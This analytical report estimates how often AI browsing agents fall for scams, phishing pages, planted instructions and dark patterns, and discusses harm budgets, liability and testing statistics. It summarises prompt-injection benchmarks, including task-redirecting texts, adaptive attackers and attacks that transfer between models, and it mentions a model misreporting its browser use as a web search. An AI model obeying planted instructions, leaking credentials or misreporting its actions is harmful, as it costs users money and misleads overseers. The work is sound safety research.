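Other tests found much higher rates than the 2% for credentials and card details. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated login pages for fictional services. When the user supplied a phishing link and asked the agent to log in, the models gave away account information in 20% to 77% of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 50% of runs, although it fell for only 6% of the credential-phishing cases in *ScamWorld*.

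In *ScamWorld*, the page's content is usually enough to identify the scam. Only about 3% of the agents' warnings cited the web address alone, and hiding the address barely changed the results. In *CredLeakBench*, the clue is usually in the address, such as a misspelled domain, and Ahmed and colleagues found that agents rarely checked where they were sending a password unless told to. An agent can therefore be good at spotting dubious offers and still log in to a convincing copy of a bank's website.

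A strict scoring rule also raises the rates in *CredLeakBench*. It counts a leak when an agent sends a password to the correct domain over an unencrypted connection, which is unsafe but different from giving the password to a fake bank. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the password in 91% of these cases. Excluding them would lower its overall leak rate from 31% to about 23%.

When agents were asked only to sort an inbox, not to log in, they leaked less often but also skipped more of the genuine logins. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell to 1.8%, but it submitted nothing in 88% of the genuine cases that called for a login. GPT-5.6 Luna's leak rate was 20%, and it submitted nothing in 59% of those genuine cases.

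Giving GPT-5-mini the official domain worked better than wording the login request cautiously. Cautious wording cut its leak rate by 51 points, but its completion rate for genuine logins also fell by 47 points. When the researchers gave it the official domain and told it to check that against the page's domain, its leak rate fell from 72% to 22% and its completion rate for genuine logins rose by 23 points.

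In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) found even higher leak rates with four older models. They gave the agents a user's social security number, payment card and password, then sent them to 91 scam sites the team had built. Without any privacy advice, agents submitted critical data in 55% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93% with Gemini 3 Flash.

Asking the agents to consider whether a site was safe before submitting anything lowered the average across the four models from 73% to 49%. Even with this instruction, agents that had called a site suspicious submitted critical data in 36% of sessions. This matches what Wu and colleagues found with newer models and different sites, so noticing a scam and stopping are evidently separate abilities.

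*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* (2026) describes generated sites that use thirty ways of drawing out personal information, without planted instructions, hidden text or dark patterns. The researchers tested twelve recent models and found that the sites could get data even from leading agents explicitly told not to share it. Classifiers meant to block dangerous content also had trouble detecting the sites, and a filter that looks only for planted instructions would miss them.

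For an exposure calculation, *ScamWorld*'s 28% is a reasonable starting point for scams that ask for payment. No single rate works for scams that ask for credentials. The 2% rate suits sites whose content looks wrong, while 20–50% is closer to the results for current commercial models when a user sends the agent to a convincing fake login page.

### Early tests with pop-ups and planted instructions

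Some of the worst published results come from models that are now old. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added a malicious pop-up to 112 tasks on copies of popular websites. The pop-up offered free bitcoin to anyone who clicked a large green button, which led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked it in 97% of the tasks, GPT-OSS in 98% and Qwen2.5-VL in 87%. Some agents then continued their task on the wrong site, including one that searched for a laptop on a prank website.

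Kara and colleagues found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups with a close button correctly. With the malicious pop-up, the preferred response was to report immediately that the task couldn't be done, which the models did in only 2–13% of cases. The results show how badly a model can do when the main thing it can click is harmful, but they are a poor guide to current agents.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested planted instructions more systematically. They paired each of 18 ordinary tasks on copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon with each of 35 texts, for 630 combinations. Each text urged the agent to click a button or link to an outside site, and one click counted as a successful attack. Each model faced each combination once, and the texts didn't change in response to its behaviour.

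On average, the attacks succeeded in 25% of runs. The rate was 13% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 17%, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed before it could click.

Success depended heavily on the attack's format and wording. In a direct comparison on the email site, buttons succeeded 46–66% of the time and links 6–9%. Rewriting the texts for two tasks to refer to the user's request raised the success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on one task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the other. The samples were small, but the results suggest that instructions written for any AI system will work less often than those written for a particular task.

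A click alone may do no harm, but Korgul and colleagues count it because it puts the agent on a site where the attacker controls everything it reads next. The agent would still have to pay or hand over data there for the attack to cause a loss, so 25% is an upper limit on how often that would have happened.

### What developers report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browser agents. In early 2026, VentureBeat described it as the only AI developer publishing such numbers. The table compares results for three of its models. The Opus 4.6 test covered an agent using graphical interfaces in general, not just a browser.

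| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Older version | 7.6% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Improved version | 1.4% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
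| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 per scenario | Off | 3.7% of attempts, 8.5% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 per scenario | On | 0% |

For the Opus 4.5 test, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach based on what has failed. The 1.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 76%.

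Attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder to exploit than others. With safeguards off, the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 11 of 129 scenarios (about 9%), but in those 11, more than four in ten attempts worked. If the successes had been spread evenly, about 31% of the scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

The Decoder reported the Opus 5 result as an attack success rate of zero for browser agents. That is the rate with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, so it doesn't apply to another company's product that uses the model without them. Opus 5 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model.

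The table doesn't show a simple trend because the tests changed between models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists one success in 148 (0.7%) for browser use without safeguards. This is lower than the rate for the later Opus 5, but the difference may come from the tests.

The security company Gray Swan has run tests that aren't limited to browsers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%. In a later Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

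Google's and OpenAI's public statements are less useful for estimating a rate. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google simulates new variants of known attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs, with each defence on and off. Gavish says training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini but doesn't give the rate, and the post isn't about browser agents. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

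### Determined attackers and ordinary web pages

To calculate exposure, we need to know how often an agent obeys the instructions it actually meets. Success rates under a determined attacker instead show whether someone who keeps trying can get through. Most instructions found on the open web are pranks or attempts to annoy scrapers, and the people who wrote them probably never tested them against the agent that reads them. When Khodayari and colleagues had models summarize pages containing such instructions, the models obeyed 1.6% of the time.

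Multiplying the 8 affected pages per million by that 1.6% gives about 0.13 obeyed instructions per million pages. Using Gray Swan's 63% instead gives about 5 per million, nearly 40 times as many, but it means treating every prank on the web as though a skilled attacker had refined it over 100 attempts.

The 1.6% comes from models without tools, and TRAP's 25% comes from texts written to be persuasive, so neither quite fits a browsing agent on the open web. A reasonable guess is that an agent would follow a low single-digit percentage of ordinary planted instructions in some way. The share that would cost the user money is probably much smaller, because few of the instructions are requests for money.

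Deliberate attacks on agents need a separate term in the sum, with their own frequency and success rate. The frequency is unknown, and a web crawl can't measure it, because an attacker may target one company's agents or put the malicious text in a private message. The success rate should come from tests with an adaptive attacker and the product's actual safeguards.

The two kinds of attack could also become harder to separate. An attacker can make 100 attempts in private, keep the version that works, and publish it on many pages. Agents that read those pages then face an attack that has already worked on a similar system. It may also work on other systems, since Korgul and colleagues found that 74–90% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other five models. If this became common, the number of planted instructions on the web might barely change, but the 1.6% figure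 would be far too low.

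## How many failures follow at scale, and what rate per action is acceptable?

If agents carried out a million tasks a day, the planted instructions that crawls have found would cause roughly one to six failures a day. Scam sites could cause 3 to 2,800 a day, a range that is wide mainly because nobody knows how often agents reach them. If agents met a scam in one task out of 10,000, they could fall for no more than 1% of those scams to keep wrongful payments to one a day. The agents in *ScamWorld* fell for 11% to 35%.

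### How much agents browse

No one publishes a count of the tasks browsing agents carry out, and total bot traffic is a poor substitute because it includes search engines, scrapers and much else. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the internet company Cloudflare that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that AI training alone accounted for 52% of crawler requests that month. PPC Land reports that browsing agents made up only 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN Security saw in December 2025.

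Agent traffic has grown quickly since then. In *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, Rijo (2026) cites HUMAN data showing that it was 2.6 times as high in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as high as in August. Most of the October rise came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September, which sent 59% of October's agent requests. Muse can run its own browser, fill in forms and check out.

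Muse also provides the best clue to the absolute number of tasks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Rijo adds that about a quarter of them used Muse on any given day. If each gave it one task, that would be about 2.5 million tasks a day, though some wouldn't involve a browser.

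Purchases are a small part of this activity. Checkout pages received 1.9% of agent requests in October, while product and search pages received 85%. The checkout share was 2.1% in August, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). Total traffic rose eightfold between those months, which implies that checkout requests rose about sevenfold. Many people still prefer to make the payment themselves. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

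Estimates of the share of orders placed by agents differ by a factor of about 25. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports one order in 6,150. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports 0.4% of transactions, or one in 250, and 0.2% of their value. Huxiu's two percentages are hard to reconcile with Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), in which the average agent order was $218 and the average direct purchase was $98. If agent orders are more than twice as large as direct purchases, agents' share of the value should be higher than their share of transactions.

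These shares still give a rough count of the orders agents placed. Huxiu reports that Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday. At $98 an order, that is about 134 million orders. Agents would have placed about 22,000 of them at Manic's rate and about 530,000 at Huxiu's. If agents instead accounted for 0.2% of the spending, at $218 an order, they would have placed about 120,000.

Traffic counts have errors in both directions. Security companies probably miss some agents because agents are hard to recognise. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity. But not every request loads a page, because sites block some of them. Sites on HUMAN's network blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August.

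### A million tasks a day

The scenario below assumes a million tasks a day, which may be fewer than Muse alone already handles, with 20 pages per task and 5 ads per page. It assumes that 100,000 of these are shopping tasks, each involving one shop and ending in a purchase. That number matches the 10% share in Perplexity's data on its Comet browser and is close to the middle estimate for Black Friday orders.

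The agents load 20 million pages a day. At 8 pages per million, about 160 of those pages contain instructions aimed at AI systems. The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed 0.6% to 3.9% of these instructions, depending on the type of model and the format of the page, except that small models reading plain text followed 8%. The agents would therefore follow between one and six instructions a day, or about 13 if they were small models reading plain text.

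Most of those failures would be harmless, such as a summary that turns into a list of random numbers. Instructions to take data or run destructive commands appeared on at most one page in 8 million, so the agents would load two or three such pages a day. Even at a 3.9% failure rate, they would follow one of these instructions about every ten days. This estimate excludes deliberate attacks on a particular company's agents.

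The same 20 million pages display 100 million ads. At Confiant's rate of 0.32%, 320,000 of the ads are malicious. Most of these do harm only if an agent clicks on them, and no study has measured how often that happens. If agents clicked on between one in 10,000 and one in 100 of these ads, they would open 32 to 3,200 malicious pages a day.

The number of dark patterns that agents encounter depends on the definition. The 2019 crawl found them on 11.1% of shops, which implies about 11,000 encounters in the 100,000 shopping tasks. The number rises to about 98,000 if we instead use the 98% of popular sites that had at least one privacy-related pattern. Charges added late in the purchase, a narrower category, affect between 1.2% and 10% of shops, or 1,200 to 10,000 tasks.

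| Hazard | Met per day | Share that goes wrong | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 160 | 0.6–3.9% | 1–6 |
| Malicious ads | 320,000 | 0.01–1% clicked (assumed) | 32–3,200 pages opened |
| Scam and phishing sites | 30–8,000 | 11–35% | 3–2,800 |
| Dark patterns of any kind | 11,000–98,000 | 7–38% | 800–37,000 |
| Hidden charges only | 1,200–10,000 | 17% | 200–1,700 |

The rows overlap because a clicked ad often leads to a scam site and hidden charges are one kind of dark pattern. The range for scam sites comes from logs of human browsing, which gave 0.03 to 8 encounters per 1,000 tasks. The lowest rate for dark patterns, 7%, is how often agents gave in to fake social proof in *SusBench*, and the highest, 38%, is the average for the agent that did worst.

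### Which input matters most

For scams, the estimated number of failures clearly depends more on how often agents reach scam sites than on which model they use. The highest estimate of how often they reach these sites is more than 200 times the lowest, while the most easily deceived model in *ScamWorld* was about three times as easy to deceive as the most resistant one.

Most of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from the number of scams the agents meet each day. If every agent fell for exactly 22% of scams, the average in *ScamWorld*, the scenario would still produce between 7 and 1,800 failures a day. If the agents met exactly 200 scams a day, it would produce between 22 and 70. Another benchmark of susceptibility would therefore do little to improve the forecast.

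A developer's logs could greatly improve the estimate of how often agents meet scams. If an agent meets a scam in one task out of 10,000, a million tasks would contain about 100 encounters, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Recognising the scam sites in the logs is the hard part, because the main blocklists flag only a minority of them at first.

The click rate is the largest unknown in the estimate for malicious ads. The estimate for dark patterns depends most on how they are defined, and more logging won't settle whether a long privacy policy should count as one. The estimate for planted instructions looks precise only because it leaves out deliberate attacks on agents.

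Traffic volume is also uncertain. Ten times as many tasks of the same kind would produce ten times as many failures in every row, but the risk per task would stay the same.

### Why the counts can't simply be added

A count of all hazards would consist almost entirely of ads that the agents ignored. Counting only the failures is a little better, but it still doesn't account for how severe each one is.

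If agents met a scam that asks for payment in one of every 10,000 tasks, they would meet 100 a day, which is within the range above. Wu and colleagues found that agents went through with 28% of payment scams, so they would make 28 wrongful payments a day. At the average agent order of $218, users would lose about $6,100 a day.

Now suppose 1,700 users a day each pay a hidden charge of $5, losing $8,500 in total. Hidden charges then look 60 times as important as scams if we count failures, but only 1.4 times as important if we count dollars.

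The losses fall unevenly, which neither comparison shows. Each of the 1,700 loses the price of a coffee. In Forter's data, 4% of agents' orders cost more than $1,000, so if scam payments were similar in size, about one user a day would lose at least that much. But fraudsters choose their own prices and may keep them low to avoid attention.

### From a harm budget to a failure rate

The same identity can be run backwards. Instead of asking how many failures will follow, a developer or regulator can decide how many to accept and work out how good the agent has to be:

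**acceptable susceptibility = harm budget ÷ (tasks × exposure per task)**

If agents perform a million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 meets a scam, they meet 100 scams a day. To keep wrongful payments to one a day, they can fall for at most 1% of those scams. The agents in *ScamWorld* went through with 28% of payment scams, which would mean 28 wrongful payments a day.

The uncertainty about exposure carries straight over to the target.

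| Scams met per 1,000 tasks | Scams met per day | Acceptable susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 8,000 | 0.0125% |

The safest model in *ScamWorld* fell for 11% of scams overall, so it would miss even the easiest of these targets. With a one-sentence warning, three of the models fell for only 2% of payment scams, which would meet the first target but not the second. The last target is so strict that a developer would do better to keep agents away from scam sites than to try to train a model to resist scams.

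### What a per-action rate hides

At 30 actions per task, the agents in the scenario take 30 million actions a day, so one wrongful payment a day is a failure rate of about 3 in 100 million actions. Measuring failures per action makes these agents seem extremely reliable, even though their susceptibility is still 1%.

The per-action rate is so low because almost none of the actions involve a scam. Suppose two agents each carry out a million tasks a day and make one wrongful payment a day, a per-action failure rate of 3 in 100 million. The first reorders groceries, meets one scam a day and falls for it. The second hunts for bargains on unfamiliar sites, meets 10,000 scams a day and falls for one. If the first agent's users started asking it to hunt for bargains, it could make thousands of wrongful payments a day.

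The rate per action also depends on how many actions a task takes. Agents in *ScamWorld* averaged only 2.6 to 3.5 actions per task, partly because each test began on the site itself. If a task takes 3 actions, one wrongful payment per million tasks is about 3 in 10 million actions. That is ten times the rate at 30 actions per task, though the harm is the same. A developer could lower its published rate by having the agent scroll in smaller steps.

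A per-action rate is still useful for comparing versions of one agent on the same tasks. A safety claim based on that rate also needs at least two other numbers: how often the agent met a hazard, and how many actions a typical task involves.

### How small rates build up

The formula that converted ad rates into page rates also gives the chance of failure over a whole task. If each action has a 0.1% chance of a harmful failure, the chance of at least one in a task of 50 independent actions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. At a million such tasks a day, about 49,000 would include a harmful failure.

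| Failure rate per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.02% |

As with ads, failures that cluster in the same tasks affect a smaller share of tasks. An agent that lands on a fake shop may give away an address, then a card number, then a password. If each affected task contained five failures, the same failure rate of 0.1% per action would affect 1% of tasks instead of 4.9%, but each affected user would be worse off because they would experience all five.

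Small risks also add up for each user over a year. Suppose the million daily tasks come from 250,000 people who each give an agent four tasks a day. One wrongful payment a day across the whole group is 365 a year, so each person has about a one in 700 chance of being affected in that time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the budget was chosen.

### Matching people

The simplest standard is that an agent should do no worse than the person it replaces, so that switching to it leaves users no worse off on average. A much stricter standard could do harm, because people would keep making the same mistakes themselves while they waited for a better agent.

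The comparison has to cover harm per task, though, not only susceptibility. An agent that opens ten search results where its user would have opened two will meet about five times as many scams. To cause the same harm, it would have to be one-fifth as likely as the user to fall for each one.

There isn't yet a human figure to match for scams, since Wu and colleagues didn't test people on their sites. People gave in to dark patterns about a third of the time in both *SusBench* and *DECEPTICON*, so an agent could match them and still accept many unwanted extras. An average also hides large differences between people. A shopper careful enough to spot the fake ALDI store would be no safer with an agent that is only as careful as most people.

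Copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses, so a page that deceives an agent once will probably deceive it again, for thousands of users. A fake shop that deceives one person may not deceive the next. Attackers can also buy access to the agent and practise on it. But a developer can correct a weakness in every copy at once, which no one can do for people. Matching the average human failure rate therefore seems a reasonable minimum for releasing an agent, provided there is also a way to detect and stop a run of identical failures.

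Matching human performance is also less reassuring at scale, because it can still allow a lot of harm. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that online fraud cost victims $442 billion in one year. If agents took over 1% of the activity behind those losses and did as badly as people, their users would lose about $4.4 billion a year. The $4.4 billion figure is very crude, because much of that fraud happens by phone or private message.

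### A cap on total harm

A fixed cap, such as one wrongful payment a day, is easy to understand and limits the total harm to the public. It also forces a developer to improve its product as use grows. If traffic grew eightfold, as it did in HUMAN's figures between August and October 2026, the acceptable susceptibility would fall from 1% to 0.125% in two months.

That is also the main objection to a cap. The benefits grow eightfold too, and it seems odd to call an agent acceptable in August and unacceptable in October when each user faces the same risk. A cap is also far too lenient on small companies. A service that carries out 1,000 tasks a day would meet a scam about once every ten days, so its agent could fall for every one and stay well under a cap of one failure a day.

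A limit on failures per task solves the second problem because it treats every company alike. However, it doesn't limit total failures, and some harms depend on the total. For instance, if agents paid enough fake shops, criminals would build more of them, and exposure would rise for everyone. It might be sensible to set a limit per task for all companies and also cap total failures for the largest.

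### Weighing costs against benefits

Another approach is to keep reducing risk as long as each improvement saves more than it costs. In the scenario, scams cost users about $6,100 a day across a million tasks, or 0.6 cents per task. Someone who saves ten minutes on each task would gladly accept that loss.

The same method works for evaluating a particular safeguard. If all 100 daily scams occur in the 100,000 shopping tasks, adding the one-sentence warning from *ScamWorld* to each task would prevent about 24 wrongful payments, worth about $5,200, but would also make agents abandon about 3,100 legitimate purchases. The warning pays for itself only if each abandoned purchase costs the user less than about $1.70, or five minutes of time at $20 an hour.

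If the developer showed the warning only at unfamiliar shops, and those shops accounted for a tenth of purchases but all of the scams, the break-even cost would rise to nearly $17.

Averaging gains and losses across users can justify too much, however. Saving a million people a few cents each can outweigh one person's loss of their rent money, and that person might never have agreed to the exchange. The method also requires putting a price on everything, including a leaked home address, which could mean junk mail for one user and a visit from a violent former partner for another. Setting aside 0.6 cents per task would repay the scam victims in full. That would answer part of the first objection, but it wouldn't do much about the difficulty of pricing harms like a leaked address.

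### Different limits for different harms

Aviation regulators set stricter limits for worse failures. European and American guidance for large aircraft allows a minor failure condition up to about once in 1,000 flight hours and a major one up to about once in 100,000. A hazardous condition must be rarer than about once in 10 million hours, and a catastrophic one, which would normally destroy the aircraft, rarer than about once in a billion. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

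Industrial safety standards come closer to the problem of browsing agents. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits dangerous failures per hour for systems in constant use. For systems that are rarely used, such as an emergency shutdown valve, it limits the probability of failure when they are needed. That probability can be as high as one in ten at the least demanding level, but must be below one in 10,000 at the most demanding.

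That second measure is essentially susceptibility. If one task in 10,000 contains a scam, a user who gives an agent four tasks a day will encounter a scam about once every seven years. That user cares whether the agent resists the scam when it appears, and a rate per action gives little information about that.

The table applies severity tiers to the million-task scenario. The budgets and the figure of ten fake login pages a day are invented. The nuisance row assumes that 48% of shopping tasks meet a less private default, as in the regulators' privacy sweep.

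| Tier | Example | Budget per day | Met per day | Acceptable susceptibility | Measured in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Less private default left in place | 10,000 | 48,000 | 21% | 63–87% |
| Small loss | Hidden charge of a few dollars | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 17% |
| Serious loss | Payment to a scam | 1 | 100 | 1% | 28% |
| Severe loss | Password given to a fake bank | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% | 2–50% |

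The acceptable susceptibility is the same for hidden charges and scams in this scenario. The budget for hidden charges is a hundred times larger, but hidden charges are also much more common. The severe tier has the strictest target and the widest range of test results, which makes it the obvious place for more research.

The comparison with engineering is imperfect because an agent, unlike a valve, faces opponents. Scammers can watch which pages work and copy them, so a failure rate from last month may already be out of date. Some failures are also hard to assign to a tier in advance. If an agent gives away an email address, for example, the harm depends on what the recipient does with it. Developers could therefore classify each action by the worst it could lead to, so that entering a bank password would always count as severe, however ordinary the page looked.

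Of the four approaches, tiers seem the most useful for browsing agents, mainly because they keep a large number of nuisances from obscuring a few severe failures. Tiers don't determine what the budgets should be, though. Human performance can serve as the basis for the nuisance and small-loss budgets, and a comparison of costs and benefits can show when a further safeguard is worth adding. For the severe tier, the rule against single failures is probably more valuable than any numerical budget, because it would prevent any decision by the model alone from emptying an account.

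### Who pays when it goes wrong

A developer that doesn't pay for its agent's mistakes has less reason to set a strict limit on failures. In the scenario, wrongful payments total about $2.2 million a year. If users bear that loss, most will never notice, and the few who do will each have a small claim against a very large company. A safeguard that saves $1 million a year becomes easy to justify if the loss appears in the developer's own accounts.

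Existing rules don clearly cover purchases made by agents. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a payment may not count as unauthorised if the user told an agent to buy something. The agents in *ScamWorld* also differed in how much they treated a user's request as authorising.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. A similar rule for agents could divide losses between the developer and the payment company. Critics would say that full refunds make users careless and invite false claims. A small fixed deduction from each refund would reduce both problems, though it would hurt the poorest users most.

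Any such rule also requires proof that an agent made the payment. Because almost no agents identify themselves, a bank or shop may see only an ordinary card purchase. The developer's logs would often be the only evidence, and the developer would have a reason not to share them.

### Limiting the damage without a better model

Developers can also reduce harm without making agents less susceptible, most directly with a spending limit. In Forter's data, 72% of agents' orders cost less than $200. Even if each of those orders cost the maximum for its price band, they would contribute only $105 to the 90-day average order value of $237, so the other 28% of orders make up at least 56% of spending. Requiring agents to ask before spending more than $200 would interrupt about a quarter of purchases and protect more than half the money.

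The spending limit has to be enforced by something other than the model, such as a payment card that declines larger charges. Wu and colleagues found no clear link between a stated budget and whether an agent went ahead after raising a concern. A limit also doesn't stop small scams. The fake ALDI shop charged $86.53, and fraudsters who learn the usual limit can price their goods just below it.

Confirmation steps can catch these smaller payments. Muse asks for approval before more sensitive actions but lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If each of the 100,000 daily purchases took ten seconds to check, users would spend about 280 hours a day checking. If they caught nine in ten of the 28 wrongful payments, they would save about $5,500, or roughly $20 per hour of checking.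 That is close to break-even and still leaves about three wrongful payments a day. People who approve dozens of legitimate purchases will probably stop reading the requests.

Asking the user only when something looks wrong would be more efficient. In 45% of the deceptions in *ScamWorld*, the agent mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead. A rule that stopped the agent whenever this happened would give the user a chance to prevent up to 12 or 13 of the 28 wrongful payments, even if the model got no better at spotting scams. The software would need access to the model's reasoning, because agents usually left these concerns out of their comments. The rule would also stop some honest purchases, and the study doesn't show how many.

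Unlike individual shoppers, developers can see many purchases at once. Suppose a fake shop buys the top ad for a popular search and 1,000 agents open it in a day. If 28% of them pay, the shop collects 280 payments. If the developer allowed only five payments to any new shop before a person checked it, the shop would collect five. This limit wouldn't help against scammers who open a new shop for every few victims, but it would make large campaigns much more expensive to run.

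Some agents pay through a commerce protocol, in which the shop hands its checkout directly to the agent. This works only at shops that support the protocol, so it could keep out some fake shops if someone vets those that join. But on Forter's network, the share of agents' orders that went through shops' ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, to 80% in the week of November 23.

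## Can a low failure rate be demonstrated, and would it last?

About 300 test encounters are enough to show that an agent falls for fewer than 1% of scams, if it resists every one and the test scams resemble real ones. Showing the equivalent failure rate per action directly would take about 90 million actions without a failure. Neither result is permanent, because attackers can study the agent and change the content it encounters.

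### What a clean test shows

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing each time it meets a scam. Its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes a clean test only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

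**upper bound after n clean trials ≈ 3 ÷ n**

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests for harmful outputs. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. But a flawed model can easily pass a smaller test, since one that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 313.

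If the harm budget is one wrongful payment a day, an agent that meets 100 scams a day can fall for 1% of them. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a failure would support an upper bound of 1% on the agent's failure rate. The agent has to be much better than the target to pass reliably, since one with a true rate of 0.5% would fail at least once in 78% of such tests. A longer test with a single failure in about 475 encounters supports the same bound. But the tester has to fix the length in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic.

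Each claim of a low failure rate also needs its own runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, calls for a few hundred runs per condition to show a damage rate below 1%. Showing this for each of the 16 scam scenarios in *ScamWorld* would take about 4,800 runs without damage.

### Measuring exposure and susceptibility separately

In the million-task scenario, one wrongful payment a day is a rate of one per 30 million actions. Showing that rate directly would take 90 million actions without a wrongful payment, which is three days of the whole service's traffic. If one task in 10,000 meets a scam, those actions would include only about 300 scam encounters. Nearly all the rest would be clicks and scrolling on pages without a scam, which don't test whether the agent can resist one.

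Testers can therefore run the 300 encounters separately, estimate exposure from logs or crawls, and multiply the two rates. The result can be no more accurate than the exposure estimate. If at most 1% of scams succeed, and agents meet between 0.03 and 8 scams per 1,000 tasks, a million tasks a day could lead to up to 0.3 wrongful payments a day at the low exposure estimate and up to 80 at the high one.

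The multiplication also assumes that the test scams resemble the real ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that such bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't test. Small differences can matter a lot. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

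Real tasks can also contain several hazards at once. When Lia and Roy Dipta put up to four hazards into their simulated tasks, average task success fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. They classify some failures as interactions because no single hazard caused them, and a developer that tests hazards one at a time would miss these failures.

### When 300 runs are not 300 trials

The rule of three requires independent trials, but AI failures tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on thousands of variations of the same school maths problems. On one problem, about 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

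A browsing agent might have a similar weakness for fake charities, for example. Running it ten times on each of 30 scam sites would then give much less information than running it once on each of 300 sites. If it always did the same thing on a given site, the test would amount to 30 trials, and seeing no failures would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10% instead of 1%.

The zero rates that developers publish have this problem too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined a selection of zero and near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A 0% reported without a denominator might even be a small rate rounded down.

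In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, none of the 1,290 attack attempts across 129 scenarios succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.23% if all the attempts were independent, but 2.3% if only the scenarios were.

### Replaying real traffic

One way to make test cases realistic is to take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then measured how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team repeated the measurement on real conversations with the new model.

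Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and generally agreed to within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

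For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as the replay. The replay was more useful when rates did change, beating that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

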